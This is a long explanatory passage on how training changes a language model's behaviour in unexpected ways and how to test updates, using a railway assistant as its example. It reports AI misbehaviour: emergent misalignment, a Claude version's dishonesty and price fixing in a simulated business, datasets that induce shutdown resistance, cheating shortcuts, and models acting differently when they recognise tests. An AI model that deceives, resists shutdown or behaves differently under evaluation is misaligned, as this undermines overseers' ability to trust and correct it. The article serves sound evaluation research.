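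$$d(q) = 1 - \cos\big(h(q), \mu\big)$$

Here *h(q)* is the model's internal activity at the end of a test question and μ is the average activity over the training questions. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between this distance and how evil the trained model's answers were averaged −0.73. In the untrained models it was −0.07. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers averaged answers in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation. The pattern also appeared in many other layers.

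They then changed the form of the training data but kept the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a computer program that gave the same advice. Converting the data to code reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%, as one would expect if code is further from ordinary questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports another sign of ordinary learning. In most of its experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the model fitted its training data better, and changing the training schedule made little difference.

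A third account is based on the *geometry of internal representations*. If behaviours correspond to directions in the network's internal activity, the directions for two behaviours may overlap, and training one will then change the other. Similarly, training the two-weight network on a new input changed its old answer because the inputs overlapped. This account may best explain the strangest cases, in which a model trained only on strings of numbers written by another model picks up that model's favourite animal. The numbers don't suggest a character to a human reader and have little apparent connection to questions about animals.

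Li and colleagues found that different kinds of bad training push a model in a shared direction only when the datasets are similar, whereas in an early version of this account they all did. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

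*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general problem with using overlap to predict side effects. Steering adds a direction to a model's activity while it answers, without training it. The researchers steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The overlap between two behaviours is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict these opposite effects. The best measure of overlap explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

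### What would tell the explanations apart

The three accounts aren't strictly rivals. Ordinary training could strengthen a persona that the network represents as a direction. But they recommend different things to someone who wants to prevent a side effect, and each has trouble with some of the evidence:

| Explanation | What should change the side effect | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of a persona | What the training answers imply about who gives them | The same bad advice does less damage in code format |
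| Ordinary learning | How close the test question is to the training data | Asking for the insecure code removes the effect of the same code |
| Internal geometry | How far the training moves the model along a shared direction | Removing one dataset's direction made another model worse |

Li and colleagues offer a further argument against personas. They told untrained models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers to imitate, and evil answers then no longer became less common with distance from the insecure-code data. The average correlation was −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples, compared with −0.75 after training. This shows that training differs from an instruction to be evil. But the fall with distance after training doesn't rule out personas, because the instruction accompanies every question, whereas a persona learned from training examples might appear more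 readily in situations like those examples.

Vetter and colleagues' other main result is similarly ambiguous. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains. Training on these stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. The persona account could explain this difference, since a story about a villain isn't evidence that the assistant is one, but so could ordinary learning, since questions and answers resemble the test more than stories do.

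In a more informative experiment, researchers could make four training sets from one collection of flawed answers, varying both whether the flaws are requested and whether the format is close to the test questions or far from them. If personas matter most, requesting the flaws should remove the side effect in both formats. If distance matters most, the close format should do more damage whether or not the flaws are requested. Researchers would have to measure the distances again after rewording the requests, because rewording a request also changes its distance from the test questions.

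### Honesty and business skills in Claude Opus

Side effects also reach released products. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that try to take advantage of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8.

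Andon Labs, an outside tester, then ran Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. The tester did not find clear instances of the misconduct seen in earlier models. But Opus 4.8 fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals, and it finished with less money:

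| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The two versions differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic says only that the training contributed to the dishonesty. Opus 4.6 had also lied to suppliers and fixed prices in a simulated business. Some of Opus 4.7's extra profit may have come from dishonesty, in which case a lower balance is partly a result of better conduct.

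Still, the case shows why removing the offending material has side effects of its own. The railway might train its assistant to spot fraudulent refund claims and find that the assistant now treats honest passengers as liars. If the staff delete that training, fraud may go up. They could try to separate fraud detection from distrust of honest passengers by adding examples in which the assistant questions a doubtful claim politely and pays a valid one at once. Anthropic was working on training to restore the business skills without the dishonesty.

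### Forecasting from the training material

Anthropic found its problem after the training. It would be better to know beforehand, and *From Data to Behavior*, the study from February 2026 that forecast a preference for pandas fairly well and one for Ronald Reagan very badly, is the most direct attempt. Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University added a multiple of the untrained model's average activity on the training examples to its activity on each test question:

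$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$

Here *a* is the normal activity on the test question, *hᵢ* is the activity at the end of training example *i*, and α sets how strongly to add the average. If the training data contains a slight bias towards pandas, the average should contain it too, and adding the average should make it easier to detect. This took about seven and a half minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 42 minutes to train the panda model. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data.

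No value of α came close to the observed 98.4% for Reagan. The forecast never rose above about 21%, however many examples were averaged (from four to 256), and it fell again at a strength of 3 because the model began to produce nonsense. The forecast was also too low for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which chose the panda 63.4% of the time against a forecast of 23.2%. Training can strengthen a faint signal over thousands of steps while leaving the rest of the model working, but adding one fixed quantity to the model's activity apparently makes the text incoherent before the signal becomes that strong.

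The researchers also tried to forecast safety. They gave Qwen3-14B prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, and before training it gave one 40.8% of the time:

| Training material | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

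The method correctly forecast a rise in all four cases, but its average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change. It also forecast larger rises for the two sets of instructions than for the two sets of code, but the code did more harm. Secure code did more harm than insecure code, so the security flaws can't have been the main cause of the harm on this test.

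### A collection of surprising datasets

Four preferences and four safety cases are too few to judge a forecasting method, and until recently researchers had only a few dozen examples of surprising side effects. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues released 6,575 datasets with such effects in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Each dataset contains about 150 requests and answers, and training on it makes a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, which include answering as if in the nineteenth century, acting distressed, resisting shutdown and giving dangerous advice. An automated search selected datasets that looked like ordinary training material and whose effects AI reviewers found hard to guess. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

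The side effects depend mostly on the data, not the particular model. Ye and colleagues found the datasets with a model of 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other models on them, the largest with 14 billion. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five. This share was 53% for the most surprising datasets and 84% for those whose side effects the AI reviewers had guessed correctly. The increases are often modest, and some effects fail to appear when someone trains the same model on the same data again. Betley and colleagues noticed this too.

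Ye and colleagues tested whether people could foresee the effects. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, excluding four who failed an attention check, and asked the rest to read examples from 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%. Chance was as high as 50% because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours, and any of them counted as a correct answer.

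The 86% is less impressive than it looks. In this study, 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have been right in about 67% of trials and beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave that answer too. If only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, with chance at 12.5%. By this stricter standard, the researchers could foresee very little, while GPT-5.6 Sol still did much better than chance.

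Developers face a harder task, because they aren't given a list of eight possible side effects. When Claude Opus 4.8 named four possible side effects for each dataset in its own words, at least one matched the intended behaviour for 81% of the datasets. That is encouraging, but every dataset in the collection has a side effect, so the test can't measure how often the model would raise a false alarm about harmless material.

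False alarms matter because most training sets are probably harmless. Suppose 5% of a company's training sets cause a particular side effect, and a forecaster flags 80% of those but also 20% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented). Out of 1,000 training sets, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 190, so only 17% of its warnings will be right. Of the 770 sets it passes, 10, or 1.3%, will still have the side effect. The forecaster would help the company decide where to test first, but its warnings would be a poor reason to reject a dataset. If the side effect is serious, the 1.3% risk among the sets it passes may also be too high.

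### When one update changes the effect of the next

All these forecasts start from the training data and the current model. In October, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Behavioral Couplings* that the model's earlier training can matter just as much, even when it has had no visible effect on its behaviour. They invented three characters with two traits each. One of them, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, such as encyclopedia entries and stories, mixed with ordinary web text. Then they trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait.

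The models showed the second trait 0% of the time after training on either the documents or the questions and answers alone, but between 23% and 93% of the time after training on both, depending on the character and the model. For example, after a model was trained on documents about Ducky and then taught only to explain science like a duck, it began urging users to let their friendships fade. A developer who tested the model after the first round of training would not have seen this behaviour.

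Hahm and colleagues call such a link a *behavioural coupling*. It is quite specific to the trait in the documents. The same model showed the hidden trait in 49% to 93% of answers when the second round taught that trait, but in no more than 10% when it taught a similar trait that was not in the documents, such as explaining science in the style of Mickey Mouse.

Couplings can also form chains. The researchers added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training in the duck style then led the model to recommend whisky 64% of the time, although no document mentioned the two together. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. This result bears on the dispute about personas. The persona account predicts the basic coupling, because the second round of training picks out a character that the model has read about. But no character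 in the documents both talks like a duck and recommends whisky, so the model must have either merged two characters or linked the traits without using a character.

The railway could accidentally couple two traits in its assistant. Suppose its training stories feature a veteran conductor who knows every fare by heart and has no patience with complaints. The staff train the assistant on these stories in June, and it stays polite. In September they train it to quote fares from memory, and it starts to brush off complaints. Staff who checked only the September material would not find the cause. They should therefore keep everything they train the assistant on and search it for traits that appear alongside the one they are about to teach. They can't do this for the material that the model's original developer used.

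Prompting can reveal some couplings with less work than training. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the models to show the first trait, with no second round of training, the hidden trait appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. It never appeared in models that had not been trained on the documents. Before the September training, the railway's staff could tell the assistant in its prompt to quote fares from memory and then ask it about lost luggage. If it turns rude, they have found the problem with very little work. They learn less if it stays polite, because training in the study sometimes brought out the hidden trait more strongly than prompting did.

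### Forecasting from a trial run

Forecasts improve once a developer has trained a few versions and measured them. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they also gave it on others, such as home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line:

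$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The two *p*'s are the rates of the behaviour on the other subject and on the trained one. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose *a* is −1 and *b* is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe advice on half of medical questions should then give it on about 16% of questions about repairs. If the medical rate is 84%, the forecast for repairs is 31%, and if it is 98%, the forecast is 50%.

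The line fitted all the models together very well. To test whether it could forecast results for a new model, the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its results from the others. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. (An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) The method therefore works well for sycophancy but is less accurate for unsafe advice, where one model had a much flatter line than the rest on one pair of subjects.

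Rates of sycophancy were roughly equal on the two subjects. If the railway's sample conversations teach the assistant to flatter passengers in 80% of its answers about fares, the staff should expect flattery in about 80% of its answers on everything else. Changing the learning rate or using an adapter wouldn't help much, because these settings mostly reduce the behaviour elsewhere by reducing it on the trained subject too. Training just three of the network's last layers did reduce unsafe advice on other subjects for a given rate on the trained subject, but it had no such effect on sycophancy.

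This kind of forecast needs a trained model, so it can't screen material before any training, although a short trial run on a copy may be enough. It also works only for a behaviour that the developer has thought of and can measure on the trained subject. For example, a developer training a model on bird names would not have thought to measure how often it wrote about birds as if it were in the nineteenth century.

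### What to use the forecasts for now

The methods that work before training can help staff decide what to test, but they are not reliable enough to approve a release. Having a frontier model read the material costs very little, and its guesses can suggest tests the railway's staff would not have thought of. The staff could ask it for ten possible side effects of the fares material and write a few conduct cases for each. They should also ask what sort of person would write the sample answers, because asking this might have exposed the problems with both the insecure code and the bird names. If the answer is "someone who is tired of passengers", they can rewrite the samples before training.

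Adding the average activity to the model is less useful to most developers. The method needs access to the model's internals, someone has to choose how strongly to add the activity, and its worst errors were for the largest changes. A forecast that a preference will rise from 9% to 22% might lead a developer to accept a change that turns out to be nearly total. Developers would do better to treat any forecast rise as a reason for a trial run and ignore its predicted size.

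In their written forecast, the staff should still start from "no change" for most kinds of conduct, and give it a lower probability wherever the reading, the prompt test or the trial run gives a warning. Suppose they would normally be 97% sure that the assistant will stay as polite about lost luggage as before. If a frontier model then points out that the sample answers sound impatient, they might lower that to 80% and test 300 luggage conversations instead of 30. They should keep the full set of conduct tests even when every forecast is reassuring, because informed readers of the training data often failed to guess the side effects found in this research.

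## Testing the updated system against the earlier predictions

After the railway's assistant learns that refunds begin at a 30-minute delay, the staff run their frozen test cases on the new version. The right answer should not have changed in 800 of them. The old version got 720 of these right and the new one gets 728, which raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. A developer who looked only at the average would probably release the update.

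The results look worse when the staff compare the two versions case by case:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 688 | 32 | 720 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 728 | 72 | 800 |

The new version gets 32 questions wrong that the old one got right. The average doesn't show these losses because 40 other answers improved, but those improvements don't help a passenger who relied on one of the 32. The staff had forecast that 98% of the 720 right answers would stay right, which implied about 14 losses, less than half the actual number.

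### Counting negative flips

The usual measure of this damage is the *negative flip rate*, the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. It comes from research on image recognition, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2021:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(\text{old right and new wrong on case } i\big)$$

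The symbol **1** counts 1 for each such case and 0 for every other. The railway's rate is 32/800, or 4%.

Researchers have since divided the same count by other totals. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give the railway 32/720, or 4.4%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out that the original rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, so a very accurate model always has a low rate. It therefore also calculates the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For the railway this is 32/72, or 44%, so the update introduced nearly half of the new assistant's mistakes on these cases.

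Some developers now set a limit on the rate and train the new model to stay within it. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a model that is learning to decline unanswerable questions. Such a model could easily start declining questions it used to answer correctly, so the method limits how many of those correct answers the model may lose.

Negative flips are common even in updates that are clearly improvements. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from families such as Llama and Qwen. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 points in five of the six updates, and by 29 in the sixth. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed between 17 and 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old version had solved.

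Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that might reveal which answers had flipped without marking them all. They measured how often each sign ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On a set of multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, the new model's low confidence in its answer scored 82–85%. This fell to 59–63% when they included all the questions, a fairer test of live use, where nobody knows which questions the old model would have got right. On harder maths and on programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer often helped, but no sign worked best everywhere.

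They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This fixed some flips but lost some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The railway has another reason to avoid this, since its old assistant would tell passengers that refunds begin at 60 minutes.

### Testing for a net change

The railway's results are *paired*, since both versions answered the same questions. The standard way to check paired right-or-wrong results for a net change is McNemar's test. It ignores the 728 cases on which the versions agree (688 that both got right and 40 that both got wrong) and looks only at the 72 that changed. If the update made the assistant neither better nor worse overall, each of these was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* for the 32 losses and *c* for the 40 gains,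 the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|32-40|-1)^2}{32+40} = \frac{49}{72} \approx 0.68$$

Subtracting 1 is a *continuity correction*, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth theoretical curve. By convention, the result has to exceed 3.84 to count as evidence of a change, which would have required a split of at least 45 to 27. The result was 0.68, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 41% of the time, so the staff can't say that the new assistant is better on these cases.

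These results also don't show that the update did no harm. If the update had corrected all 80 of the old errors and all 72 of the new version's errors had been negative flips, accuracy would still have been 91%. The test statistic would have been 0.32, even weaker evidence of a net change, although the update would have broken more than twice as many answers as it did.

If each of the 720 answers had a 2% chance of flipping, independently of the others, 32 or more would flip less than once in 10,000 tries. Real flips tend to come in groups, because several questions may depend on the same lost fact, so a large count is less surprising than this calculation suggests. Even so, the staff's forecast of how many answers the update would change was clearly too low.

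As with rare failures, the Brier score would barely have shown the mistake. Predicting a 98% chance of survival for all 720 answers scores 0.0431, while 95.6%, the best single prediction in hindsight, would have scored 0.0425.

### Separating real changes from variation between runs

The update may not have caused all 32 flips. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences in the computation can change which word it picks when two are almost equally likely. Some of the 720 right answers and some of the 80 wrong ones are therefore due to chance.

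The staff can estimate how many flips come from this variation by running the old version twice. If 12 of its 720 right answers are wrong on the second run, then roughly 20 of the 32 flips are probably due to the update, but the staff don't yet know which 20.

To find out, they need to ask each question several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient's score has changed by more than the error in the measurement. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of Llama and two of Qwen, ten times each, and calculated for every question

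$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here *p* is the share of the ten answers that were right, and *S* is an estimate of how far two such shares typically differ through noise. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96:

| Update | Accuracy | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
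| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

The shares in the last two columns are probably too high. Cacioli used one estimate of noise for all the questions in each pair, and in both pairs a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. But if a model gets a question right half the time, its scores on two sets of ten runs will differ by two or more about half the time, even without an update. However, 71% of the flagged questions in Llama and 84% in Qwen changed by at least four answers in ten, so each small gain in accuracy still looks like the difference between two much larger movements.

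The losses were also concentrated in certain subjects. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved overall in the other three subjects tested. The railway should break down its results by subject.

Comparing one run of each version, as the railway did, shows roughly what changed. For Llama, a single comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, and the repeated runs did not confirm 83 of them. The single comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the repeated runs classed as changed.

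The staff could run each of the 32 flipped questions ten more times on both versions, leaving out the original runs because those results were used to choose the questions. A drop of five or more right answers would be good evidence of a real change, since chance produces one that large at most about 2% of the time. Ten runs are too few to detect a fall from 95% to 85%, so the staff need hundreds of runs where a drop that small would matter. They should also repeat some of the 688 questions that seemed unaffected.

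### What the railway's results mean for release

The other 200 cases test the new rule itself. The assistant is right in 96 of the 100 that ask about the rule directly and in 61 of the 100 that depend on its consequences. The overall score of 88.5% on all 1,000 cases does not show this difference.

| Result | What it means for release |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 91%, up from 90% | No good evidence of an improvement, so no argument for release |
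| 32 negative flips, against a forecast of about 14 | Hold the update until someone has read all 32 and looked for a cause |
| 96 of 100 direct questions right | The assistant can state the rule, but the four failures need checking |
| 61 of 100 consequences right | The assistant must not decide claims |

The last result is the most serious. With only 100 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, and even at 70% the assistant would get three out of ten such cases wrong. The staff might consider letting the assistant explain the rule and pass every claim to a person. But passengers who ask when refunds begin will often go on to describe a late train, so this would only work if the assistant reliably detected when a question had become a claim, and the staff would have to test that handover too.

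A single flip among the conduct cases could be enough to stop the release. For the other cases, the staff's more detailed forecast allowed for 3 flips among 600 unrelated cases and about 11 among 120 that mention delays or refunds. If most of the 32 flips are in the delay and refund cases, the staff correctly predicted where the damage would occur but underestimated its size. If most are in unrelated cases, such as those about bicycles and lost property, the staff have misunderstood what the update does and should trust their other forecasts less.

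Whatever they repair, they will need some new cases for the next round, because they will already have studied the failures in this one.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the staff also make 300 attempts to get the assistant to reveal another passenger's bookings, and it refuses every time. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of such attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is given by

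$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the system passes all *n* trials, the staff can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is about 10% for 30 trials, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how often people make such attempts. At the assumed rate of one in 20,000 conversations, 100,000 conversations will include about five attempts. The expected number of disclosures is then 0.05, at an expected cost of £2,500 if each disclosure costs £50,000. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a rare kind of request, but it would not be for one that people make a thousand times a day.

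The rule is easy to misuse because it assumes independent trials. If the staff invent ten tricks and word each of them 30 ways, and a trick either works in every wording or in none, they have run only ten independent trials, and the limit is about 26%. The trials must also resemble what people will actually try, since testing 300 polite requests gives little evidence of how the system will respond to a caller who pretends to be the police.

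Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of messages. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 200,000 messages, a developer would need to test about 600,000 messages and see no failures.

### Finding changes without writing a test for each

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to count. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares a model's free-form answers before and after a change and describes the differences in words.

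The system starts with a large collection of prompts, sorted into clusters by subject. Both versions of the assistant answer every prompt. For each cluster, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. For the railway, it might propose that the new assistant apologises less when a passenger has lost something.

The next step is a blind test. Another language model gets the hypothesis and a single answer to a prompt that wasn't used to form the hypothesis, with no label showing which version wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version or the other. If the hypothesis is useful, answers from the two versions should get different scores. The researchers measure this by the *AUC*, the chance that the scores correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each version. Guessing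 gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Testing many hypotheses creates a problem of its own. If the system tested 135 worthless hypotheses and accepted any that had less than a 5% chance of doing so well by luck, it would accept about seven. The researchers therefore use *false-discovery control*. They list the hypotheses in order of their *p*-values (the chance of doing so well by luck), smallest first, and find the largest *k* for which

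$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

where *m* is the number of hypotheses. They accept the first *k*. This is designed to keep the expected share of false ones among those accepted to 5% or less. If 41 out of 135 pass, about two of them may be false.

To check that the system could find known differences, Pope and colleagues prompted a model to adopt 36 personas, one at a time, and ran the system four times for each. In every run, at least one hypothesis correctly described the persona, even though the researchers counted only hypotheses from clusters about other traits. On average, 65% of those clusters produced a correct description. The test was fairly easy because the researchers had chosen personas that show clearly in open-ended text, and a single correct description out of as many as 35 counted as success.

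They then tried it on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights after ten successive direct edits with ROME. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes barely changed, but its free-form answers did. An average of 41 of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, 37 of 50 on prompts about people and social groups, and 13 of 15 on prompts about common misconceptions.

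The edited model often brought up Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the new facts had apparently affected unrelated answers. The model also tended to treat ordinary prompts as assessment forms, perhaps because the edits used structured questions. According to the summary of the results, it was also more willing to justify harm or deception. This last finding should be checked before anyone relies on it, because the blind tests cover individual hypotheses, not the summary that a language model writes from them. A hypothesis can also pass because one part of it is right. The experiment covers only one edited model, which isn't enough to tell how often edits have such effects.

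The system's findings depend on the prompts. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the system found no differences on prompts about personality, but 10 of 50 hypotheses passed on prompts about people and social groups. On those prompts, the model more often left answers blank or got facts wrong. Because the method looks at typical answers, it will probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand conversations.

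Each hypothesis costs about $0.09 to generate and test, so the railway could check 200 for around $18. It should take its prompts from passengers' real questions and analyse those about refunds separately. Otherwise, many of the hypotheses will describe the change that the staff made on purpose. When a hypothesis passes, the staff can write ordinary test cases to measure the change it describes and decide whether it matters.

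### When a model recognises a test

All of this evidence depends on the assistant behaving in tests as it does with passengers. But models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists clues such as synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. Newer models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Replaying real conversations helps, but a model can still recognise the test from a simulated tool.

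Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), though one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Their written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

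The models' success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about ignoring malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the genuine warnings for planted ones. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and the real ones were only roughly comparable, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

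OpenAI notes that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help to compare models. But the comparison becomes misleading if the new version is more sensitive to being tested than the old one. In November the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. The figures are the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut:

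| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

A tester who used the second prompt would have credited the update with twice as much improvement as one who used the first. The work took a few days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still illustrates how an update can appear to improve behaviour partly by changing how a model responds to tests.

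For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported worrying hints of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about how someone would grade its answers, but judged the effects on behaviour to be modest. Its later models show more awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to something it did. The share for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't correct the other results for it.

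These figures may also be too low. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test, and that kind of oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models before release. It reports that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

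The railway's knowledge tests are less exposed to this problem than its conduct tests. An assistant that hasn't learned the 30-minute rule can't produce it by noticing that it is in a test, but it could well become more careful about other people's bookings. The staff should therefore make the conduct cases as realistic as they can, using the assistant's normal instructions and tools and plausible names and booking numbers. They can also run each case on both the old and new versions, with and without a line saying that it is a test. If the line changes the new version's answers much more than the old one's, they should not treat better conduct scores as evidence of better conduct. If the line changes nothing, the assistant may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised the test even without the line.

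## Situations that nobody foresaw

Each of the railway's 1,000 test cases describes a situation that the staff thought of. Sooner or later a passenger will ask about something the staff didn't foresee, perhaps during a flood or after a change in the law. The test results are evidence about that conversation only to the extent that it resembles the tests.

The staff's 300 clean trials on disclosures don't test other kinds of situation, and running more of the same trials wouldn't change that. Similarly, polling 1,000 people in Leeds gives a good estimate of how Leeds will vote, but polling 10,000 more people there doesn't measure how Cornwall will vote.

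An AI system can fail completely on tasks unlike those it was prepared for. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test using games whose rules the player has to discover. With the help of hand-written software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Kinds of new situation

The mildest kind of unforeseen situation is a *new mixture of known cases*. The updated assistant correctly answered 96% of direct questions about refunds and 61% of questions about the rule's consequences. If passengers ask both equally often, about 78.5% of its answers should be right. On a day of heavy snow, nine refund questions in ten might concern consequences such as missed connections. The expected share of right answers is then 0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 61%, or 64.5%. The staff can calculate this without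 testing the assistant on a snowy day, as long as its accuracy on each type of question stays the same.

Suppose a railway replaces a flooded line with a ferry, and the ferry is late. This is a new kind of case, so the staff have no record of how often the AI system answers ferry questions correctly. Image recognition researchers call this a semantic shift, because the input belongs to none of the classes the model learned. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when a cat appears in a cartoon instead of a photograph.

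A *change in how the world works* can be harder to notice, because the question may match a tested one word for word. Suppose a new law makes railways pay refunds automatically. If a passenger arrives 40 minutes late and asks how to claim, the assistant should now say that they don't need to. But it will still open the refund form, as the staff expect from its tests.

### Why watching an agent isn't enough

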